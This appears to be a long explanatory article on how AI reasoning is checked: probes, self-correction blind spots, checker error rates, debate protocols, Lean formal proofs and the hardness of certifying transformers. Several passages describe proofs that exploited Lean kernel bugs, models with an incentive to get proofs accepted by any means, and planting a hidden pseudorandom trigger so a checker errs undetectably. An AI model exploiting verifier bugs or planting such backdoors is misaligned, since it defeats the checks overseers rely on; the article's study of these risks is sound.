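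A model can compare two numbers in its lower layers when both are in the text. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examined a model trained to combine given numbers to reach a target. When the model had reached the target, 33 of its 576 attention heads attended to the target number, all but one of them in layer 22 or below. Disabling these heads could stop the model from recognising a correct answer.

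Both studies cover narrow tasks. *The Validation Gap* tested only small models on sums of two single digits, and larger models may check arithmetic differently. Its method for tracing which parts of the network matter is also approximate.

### Errors a model detects but doesn't correct

Other probes have found information about a model's errors that the model didn't use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple probes could read both the answer a model was about to give and the true answer, so they could predict its mistakes. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) trained a single-layer linear classifier on the last-layer vectors of a model completing rows of brackets. The classifier distinguished the model's faulty rows from correct ones with 93% accuracy after training on a few hundred examples of each.

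Sometimes the model uses such information without showing it in its written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. On grade-school problems, DeepSeek's R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters rarely corrected the mistake in writing. Their reasoning ended with the wrong result, but in 55% to 78% of cases they then gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in writing much more often, on 43% of the grade-school problems and 82% of the harder ones.

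A model might get the right answer in such cases by ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem again. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the original question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning. It still gave some right answers. The researchers also found a direction in the model's vectors that distinguished these cases from ordinary correct ones. Pushing the vectors in that direction made the models better at finding errors, which suggests that the models already had some of this ability.

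Who appears to have made an error can matter as much as the error itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The study measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

The blind spot is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when a mistake appears to be its own instead of the user's. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Since the mistakes were identical, these models must have been able to correct many more than they did.

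Tsui traces this to training data. Typical examples of good replies contain no words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while examples from reasoning models often contain dozens. Training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89%, though this also prompts the model to write more.

### How good a checker has to be

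A checker that makes many mistakes can still help. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies this in tiny transformers of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters that learned to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudokus. To work out 23 × 14, for example, a model goes from 23 × 14 + 0 to 23 × 10 + 92 and then to 23 × 0 + 322. After each step it writes a verdict, and it retries the step if the verdict is negative.

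Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is right, e₊ the share of wrong steps the checker accepts, and e₋ the share of right steps it rejects. One attempt gives an accepted right step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and an accepted wrong step with probability (1 − μ)e₊. If the model keeps trying until it accepts a step, that step is right with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊).

This is at least μ exactly when e₊ + e₋ ≤ 1. Checking therefore helps whenever the checker accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right, and its checker accepts half of the wrong steps and rejects a fifth of the right ones. Over 20 steps, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 12% to 26%, and the model makes about 26 step attempts on average. A checker that rejects 80% of right steps and accepts 10% of wrong ones would raise the chance to about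 34% but require about 105 step attempts.

The theorem assumes that a model can try any number of times and that each attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Neither assumption holds for real models. A model that has already failed at a step several times will probably fail again, and Yu and colleagues show that the checker then has to meet a stricter condition.

In the experiments, checking improved accuracy for the 4- and 16-million-parameter models on hard problems of sizes included in their training. It did not help the smallest models, and the smallest multiplication model rejected too many correct steps. Learning to check also made some models better at proposing steps, even when they didn't use the checks. The best Sudoku model did as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. The best multiplication model beat DeepSeek-R1, but only on numbers of the lengths it had trained on.

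Yu and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The checkers rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they did not become better at checking overall. Rejecting a right step uses up attempts, which are limited during training, and a model can become more lenient by changing only a few weights. Leniency helps a model reach an answer before its attempts run out, but an auditor would usually prefer a checker that accepts fewer wrong steps, even if it rejects more right ones.

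Models could also go back several steps and start again from there. This helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board often breaks a visible rule, such as having two 7s in the same row, but detecting a wrong intermediate product requires repeating the earlier work.

### Learning to check from examples

Yu and colleagues could label every step automatically, but for reasoning in ordinary language someone has to supply the labels. Balcan and colleagues show that choosing among |H| candidate checkers can take about |H| examples instead of about log |H| if the checker must never accept a faulty chain and the learner sees only one correct solution to each problem.

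To reject every faulty chain, such a learner must accept a chain only if every candidate rule consistent with the examples accepts it. This works because the true rule is one of those candidates. But the learner may also reject many correct chains. Each wrong candidate might reject its own small set of correct chains, and the learner can rule that candidate out only after seeing an example from that set. The number of examples it needs can therefore grow with the number of candidates.

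The requirement falls back to about log |H| if the training data include every accepted solution to each problem and there are few of them. Any step that departs from all of these solutions is then faulty, so the learner gets examples of wrong steps without anyone writing them. This may be practical for exercises with a few standard solutions, but less so for open-ended proofs.

Guarantees about average error no longer apply once a writer revises its reasoning to satisfy the checker. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) therefore make no assumption about where the chains of reasoning come from. The checker judges the chains one at a time, and after each verdict it learns where the first faulty step was, if there was one. They count accepted wrong steps separately from rejected correct steps, and set a fixed limit on accepted wrong steps.

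That limit can make a large difference. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 rules of inference is faulty and the checker isn't told which. If it must never accept a faulty step, it has to reject each rule the first time it appears, and may reject 999 good ones. If it is allowed one such mistake, it can accept every rule until the faulty one comes up, and reject only that rule from then on. Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this tradeoff and give a measure that determines the best possible number of mistakes for any set of candidates.

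A checker of this kind can make a weak writer much more reliable. If a writer gets the next step right one time in ten, independently on each attempt, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one right step for the checker to find. But the checker has to learn from chains that its own verdicts have influenced. If it learns from recordings of the writer working with an expert, it may accept wrong steps far more often. For example, it might reject a right step that the expert would have accepted, and the writer might then try something that never appeared in the recordings.

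### When writer and checker make the same mistakes

Checking adds little if the checker tends to miss the errors the writer makes. Suppose a writer gets 10% of its answers wrong. A checker that misses a fifth of wrong answers at random leaves 2% of all answers wrong and undetected. If it misses four-fifths of this writer's errors, it leaves 8%.

The experiments with inserted mistakes don't measure this, because the model usually knows how to do the step that someone else has changed. Phan and colleagues also looked at natural errors and report that models recovered from them in less than 2% of all problems, most of which the models had solved correctly. Of the chains that reached a wrong result on grade-school problems, 5% to 11% led to a right final answer, which is still a much lower rate of recovery than after inserted mistakes. Tsui similarly found that models caught only 4% to 11% of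 their own uncorrected errors when they saw them again in a user's message.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it, even after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were. For a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting about 50% to 79% of its own.

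Hiding the writer's name didn't remove this effect, so it is probably different from the blind spot that Tsui measured, which depended on whose turn the error appeared in. Moving an answer into a new conversation may help with that blind spot, but it won't help if the checker makes the same mistake again.

Using a different model as the checker helps more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models as writers and checkers and found that they too often accepted wrong solutions from themselves and from models in the same family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker in another family. The gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

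*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models that are better at solving problems make errors that are harder to detect, but are generally also better at checking solutions. Pandit and colleagues saw both effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so that result alone doesn't show that Gemini had a particular problem with checking its own work.

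Auditors may find it increasingly hard to choose a checker with different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if both were highly accurate.

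## What longer checking, questioning and proof software add

A checker from another model family may make different mistakes, but it has the same kind of depth limit if it gives its verdict in one pass. A reasoning checker gets past the limit by writing its own chain first. For example, if a solution gives the row of cups only after instructions 400 and 440, a checker with a reach of 30 can write out the row after each of the 40 instructions from 401 to 440 and compare its last row with the solution's. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about chains of polynomial length implies that a reasoning checker with the right weights and enough tokens can perform any check that an ordinary computer can perform in polynomial time.

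### When checking the checker comes to an end

The verdict still comes from one pass, which now reads the checker's text as well as the solution. If the checker gets row 417 wrong, it will probably reject a correct solution. A second checker could look for mistakes in the first one's text, but its verdict also comes from one pass, and any chain it writes may need checking too.

This regress ends if each round of checking leaves smaller steps than the round before. The first checker replaced one gap of 40 instructions with 40 gaps of one instruction each. A second checker can verify all of those in one pass without writing anything, so there is no third text to check. If each checker writes only the middle row of each gap, the gaps still shrink, from 40 instructions to 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. A checker that can verify 30 instructions in one pass could stop after the first halving.

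The regress doesn't end if the checker's text makes claims that are as hard to check as the original step. If the checker writes "the row after instruction 440 looks right", a second checker must still work through the same 40 instructions. Even a review thousands of tokens long can consist mostly of such sentences. For some tasks, such as confirming that a tour is the shortest, the steps do get smaller, but there are too many of them to check.

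Mistakes can also remain even when the regress of checks ends. If a checker gets each row right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it gets all of 40 rows right about 96% of the time. A second checker that detects nine out of ten faulty texts would reduce the share of texts with undetected faults from about 4% to 0.4%, though a second copy of the same model would probably detect fewer. The final pass can go wrong even when the text is right. Patel's model, for example, wrote correct arithmetic and then the wrong verdict.

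### Longer checking at equal cost

Models that wrote long reasoning were the best at finding the first error in the tests by Zheng and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues, but those tests did not account for the computation used to write it. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of checker with the same total computation. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the checkers helped choose among the answers.

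The one-pass checker had 1.5 billion parameters and gave each solution a score. With 32 solutions to each problem from the 2025 AIME competition, it produced these results:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One solution at random | 51.9% |
| Solution with the highest score | 60.8% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% |
| Answer with the highest total score | 68.8% |
| Answer with the highest average score, minus a penalty for rarity | 69.1% |

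On its own, the checker did worse than a simple vote, because with many solutions to choose from, it sometimes gave the highest score to a wrong one. The penalty in the last row guards against this. With N solutions, of which n give a particular answer, it is

0.5 · ln N / (n + 1).

With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once loses about 0.87 from its average score, while one that appears 20 times loses only 0.08.

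The reasoning checker, Heimdall, had 32 billion parameters. It took about 3.1 × 10^16 operations to review all 32 solutions once, more than the 2.0 × 10^16 needed to write them. The one-pass checker added only 2% to the operations needed to write the solutions. With 10^16 operations in total, one-pass scores combined with voting were 2.5% more accurate than Heimdall, and with half as many operations they were 6.1% more accurate. Above about 2.2 × 10^16 operations, Heimdall did better if it reviewed each solution twice.

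Montgomery and colleagues explain that a checker that uses little computation leaves more for writing solutions, and that even a perfect checker can't choose a correct answer if none of the solutions contains one. Once there are plenty of solutions, writing more helps little, and careful reviews become worth the extra computation. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Singhi and others, in which reasoning checkers needed up to eight times as much computation as a simple vote to reach the same accuracy.

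These results apply less to an auditor's problem. An auditor usually has one chain to judge and can't improve it by generating more solutions, so the one-pass checker loses its main advantage, which is that it uses little compute. Heimdall was also about 21 times larger than the one-pass checker. A one-pass checker of Heimdall's size would have added roughly 40% to the compute used for the solutions instead of 2%, though it might also have been more accurate. Finally, both kinds of checker were judged by whether they helped to pick the right answer, and the one-pass checker saw only the solution written after the solver's chain of thought, not the chain itself.

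Using a reasoning checker can also be cheaper than asking a strong model to solve the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o checked solutions by a model with four billion parameters. On 181 mathematics problems, the pair solved as many as GPT-4o did alone, and GPT-4o used 193 tokens per prompt instead of 483. These counts don't seem to include the small model's own tokens, so the saving applies to someone who pays for GPT-4o and can run the small model cheaply.

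*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) points out that most reasoning checkers spend the same effort on every case, which wastes computation on obvious ones. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) describes a checker with a fast mode that produces reviews 27 to 40 times shorter than its slow mode does. In training, the checker is rewarded for identifying the exact first wrong step or correctly reporting that there is none, and it receives a further reward that depends on length. It starts each case with several fast reviews, which help it decide how much more effort to spend. But as with votes among short chains, these reviews may all miss an error in a gap that is too large for any one of them.

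### Asking questions

A checker can also leave the long computation to whoever is making the claim. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions that the prover can't predict. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, reject false ones with high probability.

Suppose a prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2y + xy add up to 8 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the correct total is 7. With 50 variables there would be about 10^15 values to add. The following method, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, needs only 50 questions. It does all arithmetic by taking the remainder after dividing by a prime number, here 101.

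- The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The correct formula is 3x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. To defend a total of 8, the prover has to send something else, such as 4x + 2.
- The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 42, although the correct value is 32. The verifier now asks for g(10, y) as a formula in y. The correct one is 12y + 10, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 32, so the prover sends 22y + 10.
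- The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 164, which wraps around to 63. The verifier works out g(10, 7) = 94 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false formula gives the correct value for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier might pick. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks that number in one of the rounds, and a large enough prime makes this as unlikely as we want. Each question also removes one variable, so the disputed claim gets smaller until the verifier can check it directly.

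Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes confirming that a tour is the shortest, for which a short written proof probably doesn't exist. But the prover may need to do an exponential amount of work to answer the questions, which a language model can't do.

In *Verifying and Decoding in Constant Depth* (2007), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any interactive proof can be converted into one where the verifier's work in each round is a very shallow circuit, called an NC0 circuit. The conversion adds only a constant number of rounds. The verifier hands much of its computation to the prover and checks the results. An NC0 circuit can base its verdict on only a fixed number of bits, so the chance of accepting a false claim can't fall below some constant. A verifier with wide gates can reduce that chance further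 by running several copies of the proof and accepting only if all of them succeed.

Noga Amit, Goldwasser and others applied interactive proofs to trained models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). A self-proving model gives an answer and then has to prove it to a fixed verification program. In their main experiment, the model computed greatest common divisors. For 84 and 60 the answer is 12, and the model can prove it by writing 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. The program confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Because of the equation, any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12, so no common divisor is larger.

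The model learns either by imitating proofs that the program accepts or by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the program accepts its proof. An accepted proof shows that a particular answer is right, which high average accuracy cannot do. If the model fails to find a proof, the user knows that the answer is unproved. The approach requires a sound verification program for the task, which is easy to write for divisors and much harder for most questions people ask language models.

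### Settling a 16-step dispute in four rounds

Debate adds a second powerful party, which tries to show that the first is wrong. Suppose two models, a writer and a critic, start from a row of cups numbered 1 2 3 4 5 and carry out 16 instructions, which cycle through swapping the first two cups, moving the last cup to the front and reversing the first three. The writer says the final row is 2 1 3 5 4, and the critic says it is 2 1 4 5 3. The judge can apply only one instruction at a time, so it asks both for the row halfway through the disputed part.

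| Round | Row after instruction | Writer | Critic | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 2 1 4 5 | 3 2 1 4 5 | Instructions 9–16 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 2 5 4 3 | 1 2 5 3 4 | Instructions 9–12 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 | Instructions 11–12 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 2 1 4 3 | 5 2 1 3 4 | Instruction 11 |

If the two agree on a row, the mistake must come later. Otherwise it has already happened. After four rounds they agree on the row before instruction 11 and disagree on the row after it. The judge carries out that instruction by moving the last cup of 2 1 3 4 5 to the front, gets 5 2 1 3 4 and decides for the critic. A dispute over 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds, and one over a million takes 20.

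If the writer has already listed all 16 rows, a shallow checker can compare them in one pass, so no debate is needed. Debate helps when the judge has only the final answers or is a person who can't read a million lines.

Debate only works if at least one debater is right. If both make the same mistake at instruction 3, they will agree on a wrong row after instruction 8. The judge can still determine which debater applied instruction 11 correctly, but that debater's final row will also be wrong. Models that tend to make the same errors are therefore poor opponents for each other.

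*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) considers an even weaker judge, whose fixed amount of memory is too small to store a position in a long text. The debaters argue about a computation by a machine with several pointers on the input. At each step the prover reports the symbol under every pointer, while the judge secretly follows one pointer and rejects the claim if a report about it is false. The opponent, called the refuter, can give up a round as soon as the prover lies, and the judge then starts again with a new randomly chosen pointer. Without this option, a lie that the judge missed could make the round go on forever.

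With this method, debates can settle every problem in P. For a machine with four pointers and a 1% chance of error, Gezer's construction uses at most 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses, however long the input is. The judge needs the coins because it can follow only one pointer at a time. A judge with limited depth but more memory, such as a TC0 circuit, could do without the coins. It could follow all the pointers at once in a finished debate, because each pointer's position is the sum of its moves.

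In the cups debate, the critic can work out any row the judge asks for. Ordinary arguments are harder to dispute, because a critic may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The critic then can't tell the judge which half to look at.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses flaws that are hard to find. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to identify a particular error. They proved that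 the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It is unclear whether real arguments meet this condition.

### Why proof software has no depth limit

AI companies mostly use the proof assistant Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a formal proof divides an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Lean's kernel, the part that verifies these steps, is an ordinary program that can carry out billions of operations one after another, and it runs longer when a proof is longer. It can therefore check a proof that an 80-layer transformer can write but could not check in a single pass.

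Formal proofs also end the regress for the steps of an argument, because they break every gap into pieces that a fixed rule covers. This makes them long, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines. When the company asked the mathematician who runs the Xena blog to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

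Models have only recently become good at translating ordinary proofs into Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors, but experts accepted Anthropic's proof in September. In November, Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. The errors were all minor, but human readers had missed them.

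### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that this statement is the one people care about. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

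People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the code required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition. The statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works. This is good evidence against mistakes such as leaving out a group, which would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against mistakes such as including an extra group, because the statement that every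 finite simple group is on the list would still be true.

Two other loopholes are easier to close. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a file can add its own axioms, assuming something instead of proving it, or contain the word "sorry", which marks a missing proof. Lean then also accepts anything built on that missing proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so an auditor can look for unexpected ones.

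The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid but exploited a bug in the kernel, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix on July 28. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the bug could have made the kernel accept a proof of any statement.

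Running a second, independent checker reduces this risk. The checker nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda. The September release notes of Lean (2026) list fixes for three more such bugs, which AI systems had found by trying to break the kernel. These bugs matter most when a model has an incentive to get a proof accepted by any means, because a model that makes an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger one.

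### The manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Xena reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counted results instead of papers.

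The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. In a note quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI had already warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

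Three withdrawals are little evidence that the papers with code were more reliable. If code made no difference, three papers with unrelated errors would all lack code about one time in six, since 55% of the papers had none. These three shared a single error, so the chance was closer to one in two. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that a sign error invalidating a step normally stops a Lean proof from compiling.

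Some of the code proves less than the papers do. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

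The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. "Appeal to authority" is a fair description for most readers, though they rely on authority for much less than they would with an unformalised paper. They have to trust Lean's kernel and whoever compared the formal statement with the original problem, but not the model that wrote the proof.

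Lean also can't show how the model found a proof, including whether it copied an idea from an existing paper or tried to get around the checker along the way. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results.

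## Whether the network itself can be certified

A one-pass checker judges one chain at a time, just as Lean's kernel checks one proof at a time. Someone who plans to use the same checker on millions of chains might prefer to prove once that it is right on every input. One pass is a shallow computation, within TC0 under the usual assumptions, but certifying even a shallow network is in general far harder than running it.

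### A small circuit with 10^90 inputs

A circuit of depth three can test whether an assignment of 300 true-or-false variables meets every condition in a satisfiability problem. NOT gates supply the opposite of each variable, a separate OR gate tests each condition, and an AND gate combines the results. If the circuit's designer claims that it always outputs 0, the claim is true only if no assignment meets every condition, so checking it means solving satisfiability, which is NP-complete. There are about 2 × 10^90 assignments, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method works for every set of conditions.

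If the claim is false, a single assignment proves it. If the claim is true, there may be no short proof, as with tautologies.

This is a worst-case statement, and solvers often handle large problems that arise in practice. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, note that verifying a neural network with a fixed number of inputs is NP-complete, yet researchers hold a yearly competition for tools that do it. Such tools still largely cannot verify transformers, according to Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. One reason is that a transformer's input can have any length.

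### Does the network accept anything at all?

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether an algorithm can determine if any given encoder accepts at least one text. Many safety questions take this form. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, we check whether it accepts any text in which a key has no value.

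No algorithm can answer this question for all encoders of a certain type that uses hard attention, which averages over only the positions with the highest score. The proof covers both exact numbers and numbers with about log n bits. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, explain that theorists often study hard attention because softmax, the usual way of computing attention weights, uses exponentials that are hard to analyse.

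The proof uses tiles laid in rows, with i tiles in row i. Rules specify the first and last tiles, which tiles can be side by side, and which can follow each other in a column. Each row can represent a computer's memory at one step, so a complete arrangement exists only if a particular program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. A four-layer encoder can check an arrangement written out as text. Its first two layers work out each tile's row and column. The third retrieves each tile's neighbours, using the fact that the tile below one in row i is always i positions later. The fourth combines the results.

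The encoder checks all the tiles in parallel, as a shallow checker does with the steps of a written chain of reasoning. Such a check can cover a computation of any length, so deciding whether the encoder accepts at least one input can be as hard as deciding whether a computation ever finishes.

Real models accept texts only up to some fixed length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens. An algorithm could in principle try every text, but with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10^1,200,000 texts to try. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that the question is NP-complete if the length limit is at most polynomial in the size of the network. If the limit can be exponential in that size, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time.

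Storing every number in a fixed number of bits also makes the question decidable. Such an encoder can't distinguish all long texts, so we can cut stretches out of a very long text without changing the output. Therefore, if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length.

### Equations and counters

The hardness proofs of 2024 all relied on hard attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved undecidability for softmax attention as well, using a network with only two attention layers and no information about token order. The first layer averages over all positions to compute each token's share of the text. The second can multiply two shares, such as those of the tokens a and b, by putting b's share at every position that holds an a and zero everywhere else, then averaging again.

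The network can therefore test quadratic equations about how often each token occurs. Any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can take any polynomial equation and tell whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

Such a network could accept a text only if it has at least one b and the numbers of a's and b's satisfy a² = 61b² + 1. The smallest solution has 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's, so the network would reject every text shorter than about two billion tokens but accept some text of about that length. It needs numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, though about log n bits are enough for a text of n tokens.

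Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that even at fixed precision, the question can be EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Their proof covers transformers in which attention picks out a single position and masking can limit each position to attending to earlier ones. Checking whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts, as someone might to compare a network with a reference version, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

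The proof builds on a counter. Suppose a text lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, with a marker after each. At every marker, attention fetches the previous number, and the network checks that the new one is larger by one. Each extra digit adds a little to the network but doubles the length of the list. In the full construction, the numbers label the cells of a computer's memory, and attention finds the latest earlier copy of each cell. With N digits there are 2^N cells, enough to count to 2^(2^N). The shortest text the network accepts has to record every step of this count, which is about 10^77 steps for N = 8.

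The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a transformer accepts any text.

| Transformer | Precision | Length of text | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, averaging hard attention | Exact, or about log n bits | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Encoder, averaging hard attention | Any | Polynomial in network size | NP-complete |
| Encoder, averaging hard attention | Any | Up to exponential in network size | NEXPTIME-complete |
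| Encoder, softmax or hard attention, repeating position codes | Fixed | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder, arbitrary position codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Two softmax layers, no position codes | Exact, or about log n bits | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Attention to one position, with masking | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

Theorists have proved that the hardest problems in NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the results for these classes don't depend on a conjecture, unlike the limits on what one pass can compute. But the networks in the proofs are artificial, and a trained network may be easier to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode such large counters.

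### What testing can and can't establish

Testing is an alternative to proof. If a network is right on 4.6 million random inputs, we can be 99% confident that it errs on fewer than one in a million inputs of that kind. This is weak evidence about other kinds of input, including longer ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a transformer to copy strings with repeated symbols. It was right every time on strings of up to 50 symbols and never on strings of 101 to 150.

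Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no general way to calculate how long the test inputs have to be. They studied C-RASP, the language of counting programs that Kraus and colleagues used, and looked for a length such that a learner that has seen all shorter examples is sure to generalise to longer ones. No algorithm can calculate this length from the size of the program, even for programs with two layers, and the same is true of transformers. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), the length must grow faster than any computable function. Yang and colleagues did find a formula for fixed-precision transformers, but the length can be exponential in the network's size.

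Cryptography gives a reason to distrust tests even when the length is fixed. A pseudorandom function depends on a secret key, and without the key no efficient tester can tell its outputs from coin tosses, even by choosing the inputs. Naor and Reingold (2004), in *Number Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo Random Functions*, built two such functions. One is secure if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (a standard assumption about powers of numbers) holds, and the other is secure if factoring large numbers is hard.

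In the first, the key is a list of numbers, and each number after the first corresponds to one input bit. We multiply the first number by those whose bit is 1, raise a fixed base to that power, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime. With the key 3, 5, 7, 2, the base 2 and the prime 23, the input 101 gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, and 2^30 leaves a remainder of 3. The inputs 110 and 111 leave remainders of 18 and 2. In practice the prime has hundreds of digits. If the circuit stores some powers of the base in advance, the calculation consists of two long products, which is why Naor and Reingold could place it in TC0.

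A correct checker can be changed to give the wrong verdict whenever the output of a pseudorandom function on the input begins with 40 zeros. The new checker is still in TC0, but it errs on about one input in a trillion. A tester who doesn't know the function's key can do essentially no better than try inputs at random. With 128 zeros instead of 40, finding an error would take about 10^38 attempts.

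An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such a function by accident, but someone could put one there on purpose. An auditor who has the weights might find the key, so this argument applies mainly to testing from outside. But certification is NP-hard even for an auditor who can see the whole network.

### Closing a quotation in 1,280 prompts

Researchers have certified some very small parts of transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) covers tasks such as deciding whether a quotation needs a single or double closing mark. A solver searches a chosen set of inputs for one on which part of the network and a short reference program give different outputs. If the solver proves that there is none, the two match on every input in that set.

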